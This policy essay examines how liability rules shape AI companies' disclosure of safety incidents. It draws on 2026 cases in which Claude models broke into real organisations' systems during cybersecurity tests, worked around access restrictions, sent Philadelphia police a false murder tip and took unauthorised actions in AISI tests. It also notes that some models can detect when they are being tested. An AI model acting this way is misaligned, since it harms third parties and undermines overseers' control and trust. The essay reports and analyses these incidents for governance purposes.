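Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but according to the report, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the cases, and published its report on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything, so Anthropic might have been able to keep the incidents secret.

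Anthropic acted quickly once it had looked, but the earliest of these cases dated from April. The company already had transcripts of what the models did, but it acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had reviewed only a sample of them after most evaluations. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to examine this gap. If fear of lawsuits had kept OpenAI quiet, Anthropic would probably have found these cases later, or never. A signatory who considers only her own company's legal position would ignore how disclosure can help other companies find their own incidents.

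The first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August, when it came across more tests with internet access while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR. No new threat of punishment had prompted the discovery. The company disclosed the break-in on 9 September, at least seven months after it happened, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

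The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that a company's duty to report begins when it knows about an incident, and that finding incidents is expensive. A law that punishes only late reporting would therefore let a company save money and avoid the duty by not searching.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covered less serious behaviour, such as submitting forms on real websites and working around access restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. In one case, on 18 July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police website had marked the tip as spam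 and never forwarded it.

Anthropic could decide how much to explain about the last incident, but it could not have hidden it, because the UK's AI Security Institute had observed it and published a report on 4 August. During the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, alongside a second report by the institute.

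### What Anthropic got wrong, and what it did not know

In July Anthropic called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By 31 August it was less sure, and listed questions it had not fully answered, including how far the models had worked out that they were on the real internet and whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs. In September it withdrew the July explanation. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. It regretted making strong claims about their beliefs based only on what they said they believed, and attributed this mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

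A strict rule against false statements would have punished Anthropic for the July report. Waiting until September would have made the report more accurate, but other companies would have had six fewer weeks to check their own tests. California's good-faith defence would probably cover an honest early mistake like this one, especially if the company corrects it. A sensible rule for people who sign AI safety cases would excuse a reasonable first explanation that turned out to be wrong, but punish a signatory who learned of the error and didn't correct it.

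In September the company also admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real. It thought its tests probably had other gaps.

One admission in the September report could be especially useful to a plaintiff. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company is now "reasonably confident" that dropping the exercises was a mistake and thinks this probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

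Much like the fictional signatory with the 40 runs, Anthropic had a worrying but ambiguous result and a product that people wanted to use. Under knowledge liability, a lawyer could argue that the company saw a warning and chose the more popular model. Anthropic could reply that the warning was too weak to mean much at the time, and that it had some evidence the exercises made the model lazy.

Anthropic published this about ten weeks before it sold shares to the public. Perhaps it could because the report explained a company's decision and did not blame any one employee. In July Anthropic had invoked a "blameless postmortem culture", the software industry's version of just culture. If one person had been personally liable for approving Mythos 5, the same paragraphs would have been evidence against her, and she might have had a say in whether they were published.

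### Which official steps responded to the disclosures

The Philadelphia police complained about the delay, not the disclosure. The Business Times reported in October that they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes their anger at hearing nothing for months. A reporting deadline would shorten only the time between detecting an incident and reporting it. The company would have to monitor its models more closely to detect incidents sooner.

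The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation appears to have begun before either OpenAI or Anthropic had disclosed a break-in, so it was probably not a punishment for their honesty. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that it began before OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates its start to the summer. If both are right, it began in June or July.

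The disclosures may not have started the FTC's investigation, but they probably influenced what it asked for. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that on 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. They covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency knew about many of the incidents because the companies had reported them.

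On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, the same day that the company pitched its shares to investors. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, and that Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Anthropic's report of 9 October can't have prompted the plan to demand testimony, because the New York Post had reported on 30 September that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was preparing to compel AI executives to testify.

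This testimony may come closer to personal liability than anything in California's AI law. Executives who testify to the FTC do so under oath, so a deliberate lie is a crime, as it would have been under the perjury clause that California dropped. The FTC can also take action against an executive personally. In January 2023 it finalised an order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, after a data breach. The FTC said both had known about security problems two years before the breach. Parts of the order apply to Rellas at other companies he may run. The case gives AI executives a reason to fix known problems, but also to avoid written records of them.

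The White House did respond directly to Anthropic. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, link the company's report of 9 October to a new requirement, announced the same day, that AI companies report incidents immediately and fix them. Administration officials called Anthropic's use of government systems "fraudulent", even though the company had briefed the White House about it. This was harsh treatment for a company that had been candid, but the requirement applied to the whole industry and was aimed at companies that report slowly or not at all.

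Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House body that announced the requirement. A company that reports an incident may therefore be informing the official whose agency is investigating it. NASA's reporting system for American pilots avoids this conflict.

### How OpenAI, Meta and Google fared

OpenAI got into more legal trouble than Anthropic, but only some of it followed from its disclosures. On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, ten weeks after the company said its models were responsible. The group accused OpenAI of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice". This is the clearest example from 2026 of a disclosure followed by a lawsuit about the same event.

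On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an injunction against OpenAI. The request cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential incidents, some not yet public. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, according to Tech Policy Press, so the news added to an existing case. Eight more states sued on 14 October, the day of the subpoenas, but they accused OpenAI of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

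Even so, in September OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models and halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor safety test results. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's promise to "engage constructively with the FTC".

Meta and Google had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Both companies confirmed the incidents. Neither was a named target of the October subpoenas, although the wider investigation may cover them. The FTC may have gone after the companies that had disclosed the most, or it may have started with OpenAI and Anthropic because they were ahead of the others and already under investigation.

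Four companies are too few to tell these explanations apart. All four admitted to something, so we can't compare them with a company that hid an incident and was later caught, and we don't know of any that hid one successfully. Most of the legal cases are only a few months old, and a fine or a dismissal in 2027 could change what executives learn from them.

Commentators have argued more about why the companies disclosed incidents than about whether investigators punished them for it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the July report was marketing. Constellation analyst Chirag Mehta parodied Anthropic as boasting that it was "much better than OpenAI" because it had hacked three companies. Ferguson suspects AI firms of frightening the public into supporting regulation that would keep out smaller competitors. If he is right, the companies gain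 from alarming disclosures, and their openness in 2026 is weak evidence of how they would treat a merely embarrassing result.

This suspicion is more plausible for the break-ins than for the September report. A story about a model powerful enough to hack a company may impress some customers, but an admission that Anthropic dropped useful safety training because employees preferred the other version is unlikely to impress anyone.

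The dates suggest that the authorities were not punishing openness. The FTC had started earlier, and the police and the White House mainly wanted to hear about incidents sooner. The evidence for the opposite view is the lawsuit over Hugging Face, the word "fraudulent" and the subpoenas' questions about incidents. Whichever view is right, an executive deciding whether to publish the next report may remember only that her company received a subpoena after publishing several.

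### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

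Part of the dispute concerns METR. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can raise a legitimate concern and still share something the company had told him to keep confidential. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's response was fair without seeing the messages and the policies.

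In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. This is plausible but hard to verify, like the predictions that nurses would stop reporting errors after RaDonda Vaught's conviction. The researchers also have a personal stake in the dispute. But whoever is right, colleagues can become more cautious just because they are unsure what they may say to an outside evaluator.

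Anthropic's agreement with METR allows employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators, who also have wide access to transcripts. The agreement covers one set of incidents and initially ran for eight weeks, so it does not give employees a general right to speak. But it lets engineers answer METR's questions about those incidents without guessing what they may disclose. California's whistleblower protection for AI staff covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so it probably would not protect employees who talk to an evaluator.

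If engineers think they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, a signatory has less to fear from leaving out the 40 runs.

### What Anthropic's stock market listing adds

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest such sale ever. Since then, its executives have had new legal reasons to be careful about what they say, some of which are reasons to disclose information.

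The first concerns the registration statement, the document a company files before selling its shares. American law requires the chief executive, the finance chief and most of the board to sign it. If it contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission, investors can sue the signatories personally without proving that they meant to deceive. The signatories' main defence is that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds for believing what they signed, so those who did not investigate can't plead ignorance. This may be the closest current American law comes to making AI executives personally liable for a gap they did not examine, though it protects investors rather than the public.

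Securities law limits how far executives can avoid liability by phrasing a claim as an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if it leaves out important facts about how the company formed it. A company that told investors "we believe the risk is low" might be liable if it did so without disclosing that it had run hardly any tests, or that 40 unexplained runs contradicted the claim.

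At least one fact in Anthropic's filing is relevant to gaps in understanding. Infobae reported that, according to the filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at the company in September. Investors can learn from this that Anthropic depends heavily on work by its own models, but not which parts of that work its staff don't understand. They couldn't learn that from a general warning that models may behave unpredictably, either.

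Such warnings can create liability if they present something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network had exposed users' data. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not mention the flaw in its next quarterly reports. A federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over the omission in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. An AI company would risk a similar lawsuit if it warned that its models "could" enter other people's systems without mentioning that they already had.

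Investors who sue over a registration statement can claim only losses below the original offer price. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares stood about 45% above that price on 4 December. At that level, most buyers in the offering would have no loss to claim, even if the document were misleading. In practice, the executives' exposure would therefore also depend on whether bad news drove the share price down.

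Executives must also certify the company's periodic reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Anthropic's first certified report will probably be its annual report for 2026, due in early 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how certification affects what the company discloses. The requirement to keep executives informed also covers non-financial matters. In 2021 the insurer First American paid nearly $500,000 to settle an SEC case. Its security staff had found a serious flaw months before the company commented on it publicly, but had not told the executives responsible for the statement. An AI company whose engineers kept the 40 runs from its chief executive could face the same complaint.

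The SEC has also tried to hold a technical manager personally liable. In 2023 it sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, and used frank internal messages about weak security as evidence that the company's public claims were false. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. Brown had by then been a defendant for two years, so his case could discourage frank messages in the same way as Mark Forkner's trial.

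Shareholders are now among the readers who can sue Anthropic over its safety reports. The SEC's general rule against fraud covers misleading blog posts as well as formal filings, although shareholders must show that the company misled them intentionally or recklessly. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court decided that half-truths can break this rule but that saying nothing usually does not. A company is therefore safer giving a complete account than a partial one, but safest saying nothing when no other law requires it to speak.

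Anthropic published all five of its accounts before the listing, when the incentives were different. Disclosing bad news before a share sale can protect the seller, because buyers can hardly complain that a company hid something it had already announced. After the sale, the same announcement may lower the share price and lead to a lawsuit from people who recently bought shares.

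## When liability makes an AI signatory speak or stay silent: a worked example

### The case for personal liability

Since Anthropic's listing, its executives can lose their own money if they mislead investors, but they run no comparable risk if they misjudge whether a model is safe. In the Fortune opinion piece *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) wants them to face such a risk.

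Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair growth supplement company Nutrafol, now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI, but wants tougher treatment for the people who run the industry. He complains that a fine on a company is just another business expense, while its leaders can make billions from a decision that endangers everybody else.

Tsetis's best argument is that his own legal exposure made him worry about dangers that weren't on a safety checklist. He pushed his teams to look for risks, made sure that problems reached him before anyone could play them down, and was willing to slow down or say no when money was at stake. A signatory who reacted the same way would have asked about odd test results long before Friday and ordered tests that nobody had suggested.

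This is one founder's memory of his own conduct, but it is plausible. The RAF Chief Engineer's reviews seem to have affected officers in a similar way.

Tsetis, however, proposes a different kind of liability for AI. American food and drug law, which also covers supplements, can punish an executive who did not know about a violation. In *Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a warehouse, and held that prosecutors did not have to prove conscious wrongdoing. The fine was only $250, but an executive under a rule like this can't protect himself by staying ignorant, so he has a reason to look for problems.

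Tsetis wants consequences for AI leaders who release a system they know to be seriously risky, ignore their safety team's warnings, hide problems, or underfund that team, rather than for every failure. Only the last would clearly apply to a leader who never looked for problems. The others mostly make leaders liable for problems they know about, which may not make AI executives search for them as he remembers doing.

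### What disclosure and silence cost the signatory

A simple calculation shows when liability would make the signatory disclose the 40 unexplained runs. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them at an AI company, but only their relative sizes matter.

If she discloses the runs, she immediately faces a delayed launch, annoyed colleagues and perhaps a smaller bonus. We set this loss, D, at 1. If the model later causes serious harm and a court holds her liable, she could lose her savings, her career or her liberty. We set this loss, L, at 100.

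Disclosure also makes harm less likely, because a reviewer may demand a fix or restrict the model's use. Suppose the chance of harm is 2% if she hides the runs (p) and 0.5% if she discloses them (d). The rest depends on the law and on how well anyone enforces it. After harm, investigators have a chance q of tracing it to her silence. If she disclosed the runs, she still bears a share s of the loss L. Finally, c is the penalty she can expect for concealment itself, whether or not any harm follows. Disclosing is the cheaper choice for her when

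D + s·d·L < q·p·L + c

The left side is what disclosure costs her on average, and the right side is what silence costs her.

| Rule | L | Cost of disclosing | Cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She pays whenever harm occurs (q = 1, s = 1, c = 0) | 50 | 1.25 | 1 | Hide |
| She pays whenever harm occurs (q = 1, s = 1, c = 0) | 100 | 1.5 | 2 | Disclose |
| Investigators trace one silence in five (q = 0.2, s = 1, c = 0) | 100 | 1.5 | 0.4 | Hide |
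| Investigators trace one silence in five (q = 0.2, s = 1, c = 0) | 1,000 | 6 | 4 | Hide |
| As above, with protection for disclosure and a penalty for concealment (q = 0.2, s = 0.1, c = 2.5) | 100 | 1.05 | 2.9 | Disclose |

Under pure outcome liability with L at 100, she discloses the runs because a reviewer might prevent the accident. With L at 50, she stays silent because reducing the risk of an accident is not worth the trouble that disclosure would cause her at work. She switches to disclosure when L reaches about 67. Here stronger liability makes her more candid, as Tsetis would expect.

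Even this depends on the reviewer being able to help. If nobody can find the cause of the 40 runs or limit the danger, the chance of harm stays at 2% after disclosure. With L at 100, her expected loss is then 3 if she discloses and 2 if she hides them, and raising L would not change her decision.

Now suppose she faces knowledge liability instead. If she disclosed the runs, s stays at 1, because the safety case is proof that she knew about them. If she hid them, investigators have to prove what she knew, which was hard in Mark Forkner's trial. If they succeed one time in five, her expected loss is 0.4 if she hides the runs and 1.5 if she discloses them.

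A legislator might respond by making the punishment ten times as severe. The signatory would still be better off hiding, now by 2 instead of 1.1. Each extra unit of liability adds 0.005 (s·d) to her loss from disclosing but only 0.004 (q·p) to her loss from hiding. Whenever s·d is larger than q·p, tougher liability makes silence more attractive.

Much of the disagreement about personal liability is about these two quantities. People who expect liability to make signatories candid tend to assume that the truth will come out after an accident and that disclosure would have helped prevent it. People who fear liability assume that prosecutors will always see a frank disclosure but that a hidden result will usually stay hidden. The companies that restated their accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley fit the second view better, since those that had admitted weaknesses generally fared worse.

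### How large the discount for candour has to be

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out a similar condition for people who have already done something harmful. Offenders report themselves only if the penalty for reporting is no larger than the penalty for silence multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the authorities catch one silent offender in five, they have to cut the penalty by at least 80% for those who come forward. Kaplow and Shavell thought the discount was often too small in practice.

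A discount of this size need not make the offence more tempting. Someone who faces a certain penalty of 20 for reporting, or a one-in-five chance of a penalty of 100 for keeping quiet, has an expected penalty of 20 either way. The authorities save the cost of investigating everyone who reports, and people who dislike risk prefer the certain penalty.

The signatory needs a larger discount than Kaplow and Shavell's offenders because disclosing also brings her a loss at work, D. With L at 100 and one silence in five discovered, she would still lose 1 by disclosing under complete immunity, compared with an expected 0.4 by staying silent. Immunity can't compensate her for a delayed launch, so a law like Denmark's might not be enough.

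The last row of the table adds a penalty for concealment and a safe harbour that removes nine tenths of her liability for a disclosed gap. With both in place, disclosing the gap costs her 1.05 and hiding it costs 2.9. Most of that difference comes from the penalty in this case, since disclosing would still cost only 1.5 without the safe harbour.

The heavier a country makes signatories' liability, the more reason it has to give those who disclose a safe harbour. With L at 2,000, the concealment penalty alone is no longer enough, since disclosing costs 11 and hiding costs 10.5. The safe harbour alone would be enough, since disclosing would cost 2 and hiding 8. It cuts s·d from 0.005 to 0.0005, so each increase in liability now adds more to the cost of hiding than to the cost of disclosing.

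Real signatories don't calculate like this. Some would disclose the runs out of conscience, whatever the penalty, and others would underestimate the chance of getting caught. Research cited in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) also suggests that people respond more to how likely a penalty is than to how large it is. If so, the calculation exaggerates the effect of a rare, ruinous punishment and underestimates the effect of a modest penalty that a signatory who hides the runs can expect within months.

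### It may be cheaper not to look

The example so far assumes that the signatory already has the test result. But she could have avoided the problem months earlier, when she set the testing budget, by not ordering the test. If the fault is there and nobody looks for it, the chance of harm is still 2%, but investigators have no hidden result to find. Suppose they blame her for the harm one time in ten. With L at 100, her expected cost is only 0.2.

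Suppose running the test costs her 0.3 in time and money. With the safe harbour and the concealment penalty in force, finding the fault and disclosing it costs her 1.35 in total, which is 1.15 more than not looking. Before the new rules, she could run the test and hide the result for 0.7, only 0.5 more than not looking. The rules have therefore strengthened her incentive not to run the test.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analysed the same problem for companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good news and keeps quiet about bad news. Its silence makes customers only somewhat suspicious, because it may not have run the tests, so the company can test its product without much risk. If it has to publish whatever it finds, a bad result costs it more, and it runs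 fewer tests.

Either rule can be better for the public, because compulsory disclosure makes better use of the information companies have, while voluntary disclosure leads them to collect more. But Polinsky and Shavell conclude that compulsory disclosure would be better if the government could also regulate testing perfectly, because a company could then no longer avoid disclosure by staying ignorant.

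They also find that the choice between the two rules makes no difference if companies pay for all the harm their products cause, even when they took every care. Customers who know they will receive full compensation don't need to know the risk, and the price already reflects it. This result doesn't carry over well to frontier AI. If a model disrupts a hospital's network, the patients may never have bought anything from the model's developer, and money can't compensate someone who dies. It would still matter to the patients whether anybody had reported the danger in time.

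Heavier penalties can also discourage a company from looking for wrongdoing. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, made this argument about companies fined for their employees' crimes, and Arlen and Kraakman give an example. If a company doesn't monitor its staff, five of them break the law and the authorities catch one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it does monitor them, only three break the law, but the monitoring leaves evidence and the authorities catch half. The company then expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. Not monitoring is therefore cheaper, whatever the size of the fine.

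The result depends on the numbers. In another of their examples, monitoring leaves only two offenders, each with a one-in-three chance of being caught. The company then expects to pay two thirds of a fine, so a large enough fine would persuade it to monitor. AI testing might resemble either example. Engineers who find a fault can sometimes train it out of the model, which makes looking worthwhile, but they may also find something they have to explain and can't, as with the 40 runs.

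Arlen and Kraakman would penalise the company for failing to monitor. In the first example, suppose that a company which monitors properly pays nothing for the offences it uncovers, while one that doesn't monitor risks fines of twice the cost of monitoring. Monitoring then costs half as much as not monitoring. A similar duty would work for the signatory. If she can expect a penalty of 1.5 for skipping tests she had agreed to run, not looking costs her 1.7 in total, while looking and disclosing costs 1.35.

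That calculation assumes the fault is there, but she doesn't know this when she plans the tests. If she thinks the test has one chance in ten of finding a fault, an expected penalty of about 0.4 is enough to make her run it. If she is sure it will find one, the penalty has to be more than 1.15. A fixed penalty therefore works least well on a signatory who already suspects something is wrong.

Very heavy liability could also make her look, provided the law protected what she disclosed, which is a point in Tsetis's favour. With L at 1,000 and the safe harbour in force, looking and disclosing would cost her 1.8 and not looking would cost her 2, even without a duty to test. Without the safe harbour, disclosing would cost her 6, so she would be better off not looking.

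### Judging the work or the result

A duty to run tests holds the signatory accountable for how she worked, while outcome liability holds her accountable for the result. Psychologists have compared the two in experiments. In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability, and Tetlock later drew on it in advice to American intelligence agencies. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers conclude that accountability can make people take contrary evidence more seriously, but can also make them defensive and more committed to a failing plan.

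Most of the experiments favour judging people on their methods. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that people who had to justify how they reached a decision searched for information more thoroughly, estimated probabilities better and were less likely to keep investing in failing projects. One explanation is that they felt safe as long as they used a defensible method. People who had to answer for results may have been under too much stress to think flexibly. A signatory who has promised her company a launch on Friday, and who will suffer if it goes wrong, may similarly become very good at explaining away the 40 runs.

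Patil and colleagues doubt that these findings apply to real organisations. The participants usually had no idea which methods their evaluators preferred, so they had to prepare for any criticism. Employees generally know which procedure their boss approves of and may follow it even when it is bad. In many of the experiments, the people judged on their methods also got an interview about their reasoning, while the others sometimes got only a score or a bonus. The interviews may have made people feel respected, which may explain some of the benefit.

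In a longer experiment, people judged on accuracy became better forecasters than people judged on method. For *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) had more than 1,000 people spend ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer for accuracy, method, both or neither. The accuracy group's lead over the method group grew over time, but the method group was better at sharing knowledge that improved other people's forecasts. People who answered for both were more accurate than the method group and better at sharing than the accuracy group.

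The forecasters had up to 137 questions to learn from, but a signatory gets almost no such feedback. If she carelessly signs ten safety cases, each with a 2% chance of serious harm, she has about an 82% chance of never seeing any. Neither she nor anyone else could then learn much about her judgement from her record. Accountability for method also did best when people had to share knowledge with decision-makers, which is what a safety case is meant to do. The research is therefore a reason to judge signatories mainly on how they worked, as long as the rule doesn't become a form-filling exercise.

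### A signed list of what nobody understands

A rule for AI safety cases could require the signatory to attach a signed list of the important things the company does not understand about the model. Leaving out the 40 runs would then make the list false, so statement liability would cover silence as well as lies. American intelligence analysts have worked under a milder requirement since 2007. Tetlock and Mellers quote a directive that requires analysts to express their uncertainties properly and to separate evidence from assumptions.

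One objection is that the signatory will list every trivial worry, and the reviewer may then overlook the 40 runs. Disclosure then has almost no consequences for her at work, but the chance of harm stays at 2%. If the safe harbour still covers her, her expected loss is 0.2 with the padded list and 1.05 with an honest one, so a badly designed safe harbour would give her an incentive to pad the list.

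The law should therefore protect only entries that a reviewer can use. Each could state what the engineers saw and how often, which explanations they considered, what harm might follow and which experiment might settle the question. The signatory would have to list the most dangerous entries first, and a general warning that the model may behave unpredictably would not protect her. If she expected the authorities to treat a result buried in a padded list as concealment even a third of the time, she would be slightly worse off padding the list than being honest.

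The reviewer still has to decide when a list is padded, and signatories will dispute those decisions. But the reviewer can decide before release and send the list back while the signatory can still correct it. That is fairer than having a jury decide after an accident whether entry 37 was prominent enough.

### A signature limited to what she knows

The signatory could certify that the safety case is complete and accurate as far as she knows. She should not have to certify that the model is safe, because she can't know that. Threatening her with ruin over a fault that nobody could have found adds to her fear without giving her anything useful to do. It may also lead her to copy what every other company writes. Tetlock and Mellers mention fund managers who herd together on the theory that "they can't fire all of us".

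But if her signature covers only what she knows, she benefits from knowing little, as QinetiQ's signatory would have in the Nimrod case. She should also have to list what she read, whom she questioned and which results she checked herself, as the final version of California's SB 1047 would have required. Senior engineers could sign short statements that they had told her about every unexplained result in their area. This wouldn't stop people who had agreed to lie, but it would make it hard for her to claim later that nobody had told her.

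A company might respond by choosing a signatory who is too junior to ask awkward questions. To prevent this, the rule would have to name the position that must sign, such as chief technology officer, and give whoever holds it the right to see any test result.

### Protection for what she lists

Under the safe harbour, prosecutors could not punish the signatory over a gap she had properly listed, or use the entry as evidence that she was reckless. Unlike Denmark's immunity, this protection must continue after an accident, because her liability for harm arises only then.

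Critics will say that this lets her describe the 40 runs, recommend release anyway and escape punishment if the model breaks into the hospital. After disclosure, her expected liability is only 0.05, so the threat of punishment gives her little reason to prevent the accident. The victims' families would find this hard to accept.

The safe harbour protects only the signatory from one kind of punishment, and it doesn't entitle anyone to release the model. The reviewer has read the entry and can refuse the release, and the company still has to pay for the harm. The signatory would also lose the protection if she understated the result or ignored a condition the reviewer had imposed. Excluding every "reckless" disclosure as well would bring back much of her fear, because she would be unsure what counts as reckless.

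The size of the discount could also depend on timing. Kaplow and Shavell argue that a person who confesses should get a large reduction if the police have little evidence and a small one if they already have a strong case. A signatory who lists the runs before any outsider asks would receive full protection. If she adds them after an inspector has requested the logs, she should receive much less.

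### Agreed tests, and time to look for surprises

A duty to test must be specific enough to enforce. Before the final round of testing, the company and an outside reviewer could agree on which tests to run and how many times. The signatory would pay a penalty for skipping a test without permission, but not for any result she disclosed.

This might produce a checklist that everyone completes without learning much. Polinsky and Shavell describe American rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test whether a mattress resists fire, but not whether its smoke is poisonous. An AI company could likewise run every agreed test and never try the exercise that would have exposed the fault, as Anthropic did before its models broke into real systems. According to research cited in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier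 and colleagues, 2025), Japan's nuclear safety system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the Fukushima disaster, while formal compliance continued.

Part of the agreed budget should therefore pay people outside the product team to look for whatever they think others have missed. Nobody can specify in advance what these people should find, but the reviewer can check how much time they had and which results they could see. The list of tests would also need revising for each new model, especially since some models can detect when they are being tested.

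Even so, the developer knows more about its model than the reviewer does and can steer the discussion towards tests the model will pass. Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts and lawmakers may set monitoring duties badly, but they still prefer a poorly specified duty to heavy liability alone, because the duty produces some monitoring and liability alone may produce none.

The agreed tests also shouldn't just be the ones other companies already run. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found this careless because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved. On that reasoning, a signatory could not excuse skipping a cheap test by pointing out that her competitors had skipped it too.

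### Somebody who checks the raw results

The penalty for concealment works only if someone has a realistic chance of discovering it. In the example, the signatory expects to lose 2.5 if she conceals the runs. If concealed results are discovered one time in 50, the penalty would have to be 125, more than she would lose for the harm itself.

Inspectors can improve these odds without reading every transcript. An inspector who reads a random 50 of the 1,000 has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the 40 runs. If inspectors pick one test in four, the overall chance is about 22%, and a penalty of 11 or 12 would be enough. They would still have to recognise what they were reading, which is easier for a stolen password than for a subtle change in how a model reasons.

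Kaplow and Shavell's argument about saving resources suggests that inspectors should spend less time on gaps that companies have already reported. They could concentrate on safety cases that list suspiciously few gaps. But if longer lists meant fewer inspections, companies would have another reason to pad them, so inspectors should also pick some safety cases at random.

A company that hires its own inspectors may get lenient ones. Arlen and Kraakman warn that a company can withhold crucial information from outside monitors, or privately arrange for them to monitor badly. A regulator could choose the inspectors and pay them from a levy on all developers. Companies will object, fairly, that outsiders might leak their secrets. Confidentiality agreements can deal with much of that concern, as long as they don't stop inspectors from reporting a missing result.

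### Making the company pay instead

The case for making the company pay for the harm itself is much stronger than the case for making the signatory pay. Few people could pay for even a small part of the damage from a serious accident. Arlen and Kraakman give this as a main reason for holding companies liable, and add that a company can often identify and discipline its staff more cheaply than the state can. The company also sets the launch date, the testing budget and the signatory's bonus, so it controls most of what she stands to lose by disclosing.

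Companies already face some liability of this kind. In America, people can sue a developer whose carelessness injures them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that is told to make money and hacks into bank accounts. The developer may be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against this. But a victim may never learn that an AI system was involved, and the company cannot pay more than it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over lawsuits if they had to pick one.

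Tsetis would object that executives now treat company liability as an expense. Arlen and Kraakman partly agree, because in a company with many shareholders, managers bear much of the burden of looking for problems but don't directly pay the fine. The law may therefore also need penalties aimed at managers. Company liability can discourage testing too, since their example of the fine that never works is about a company.

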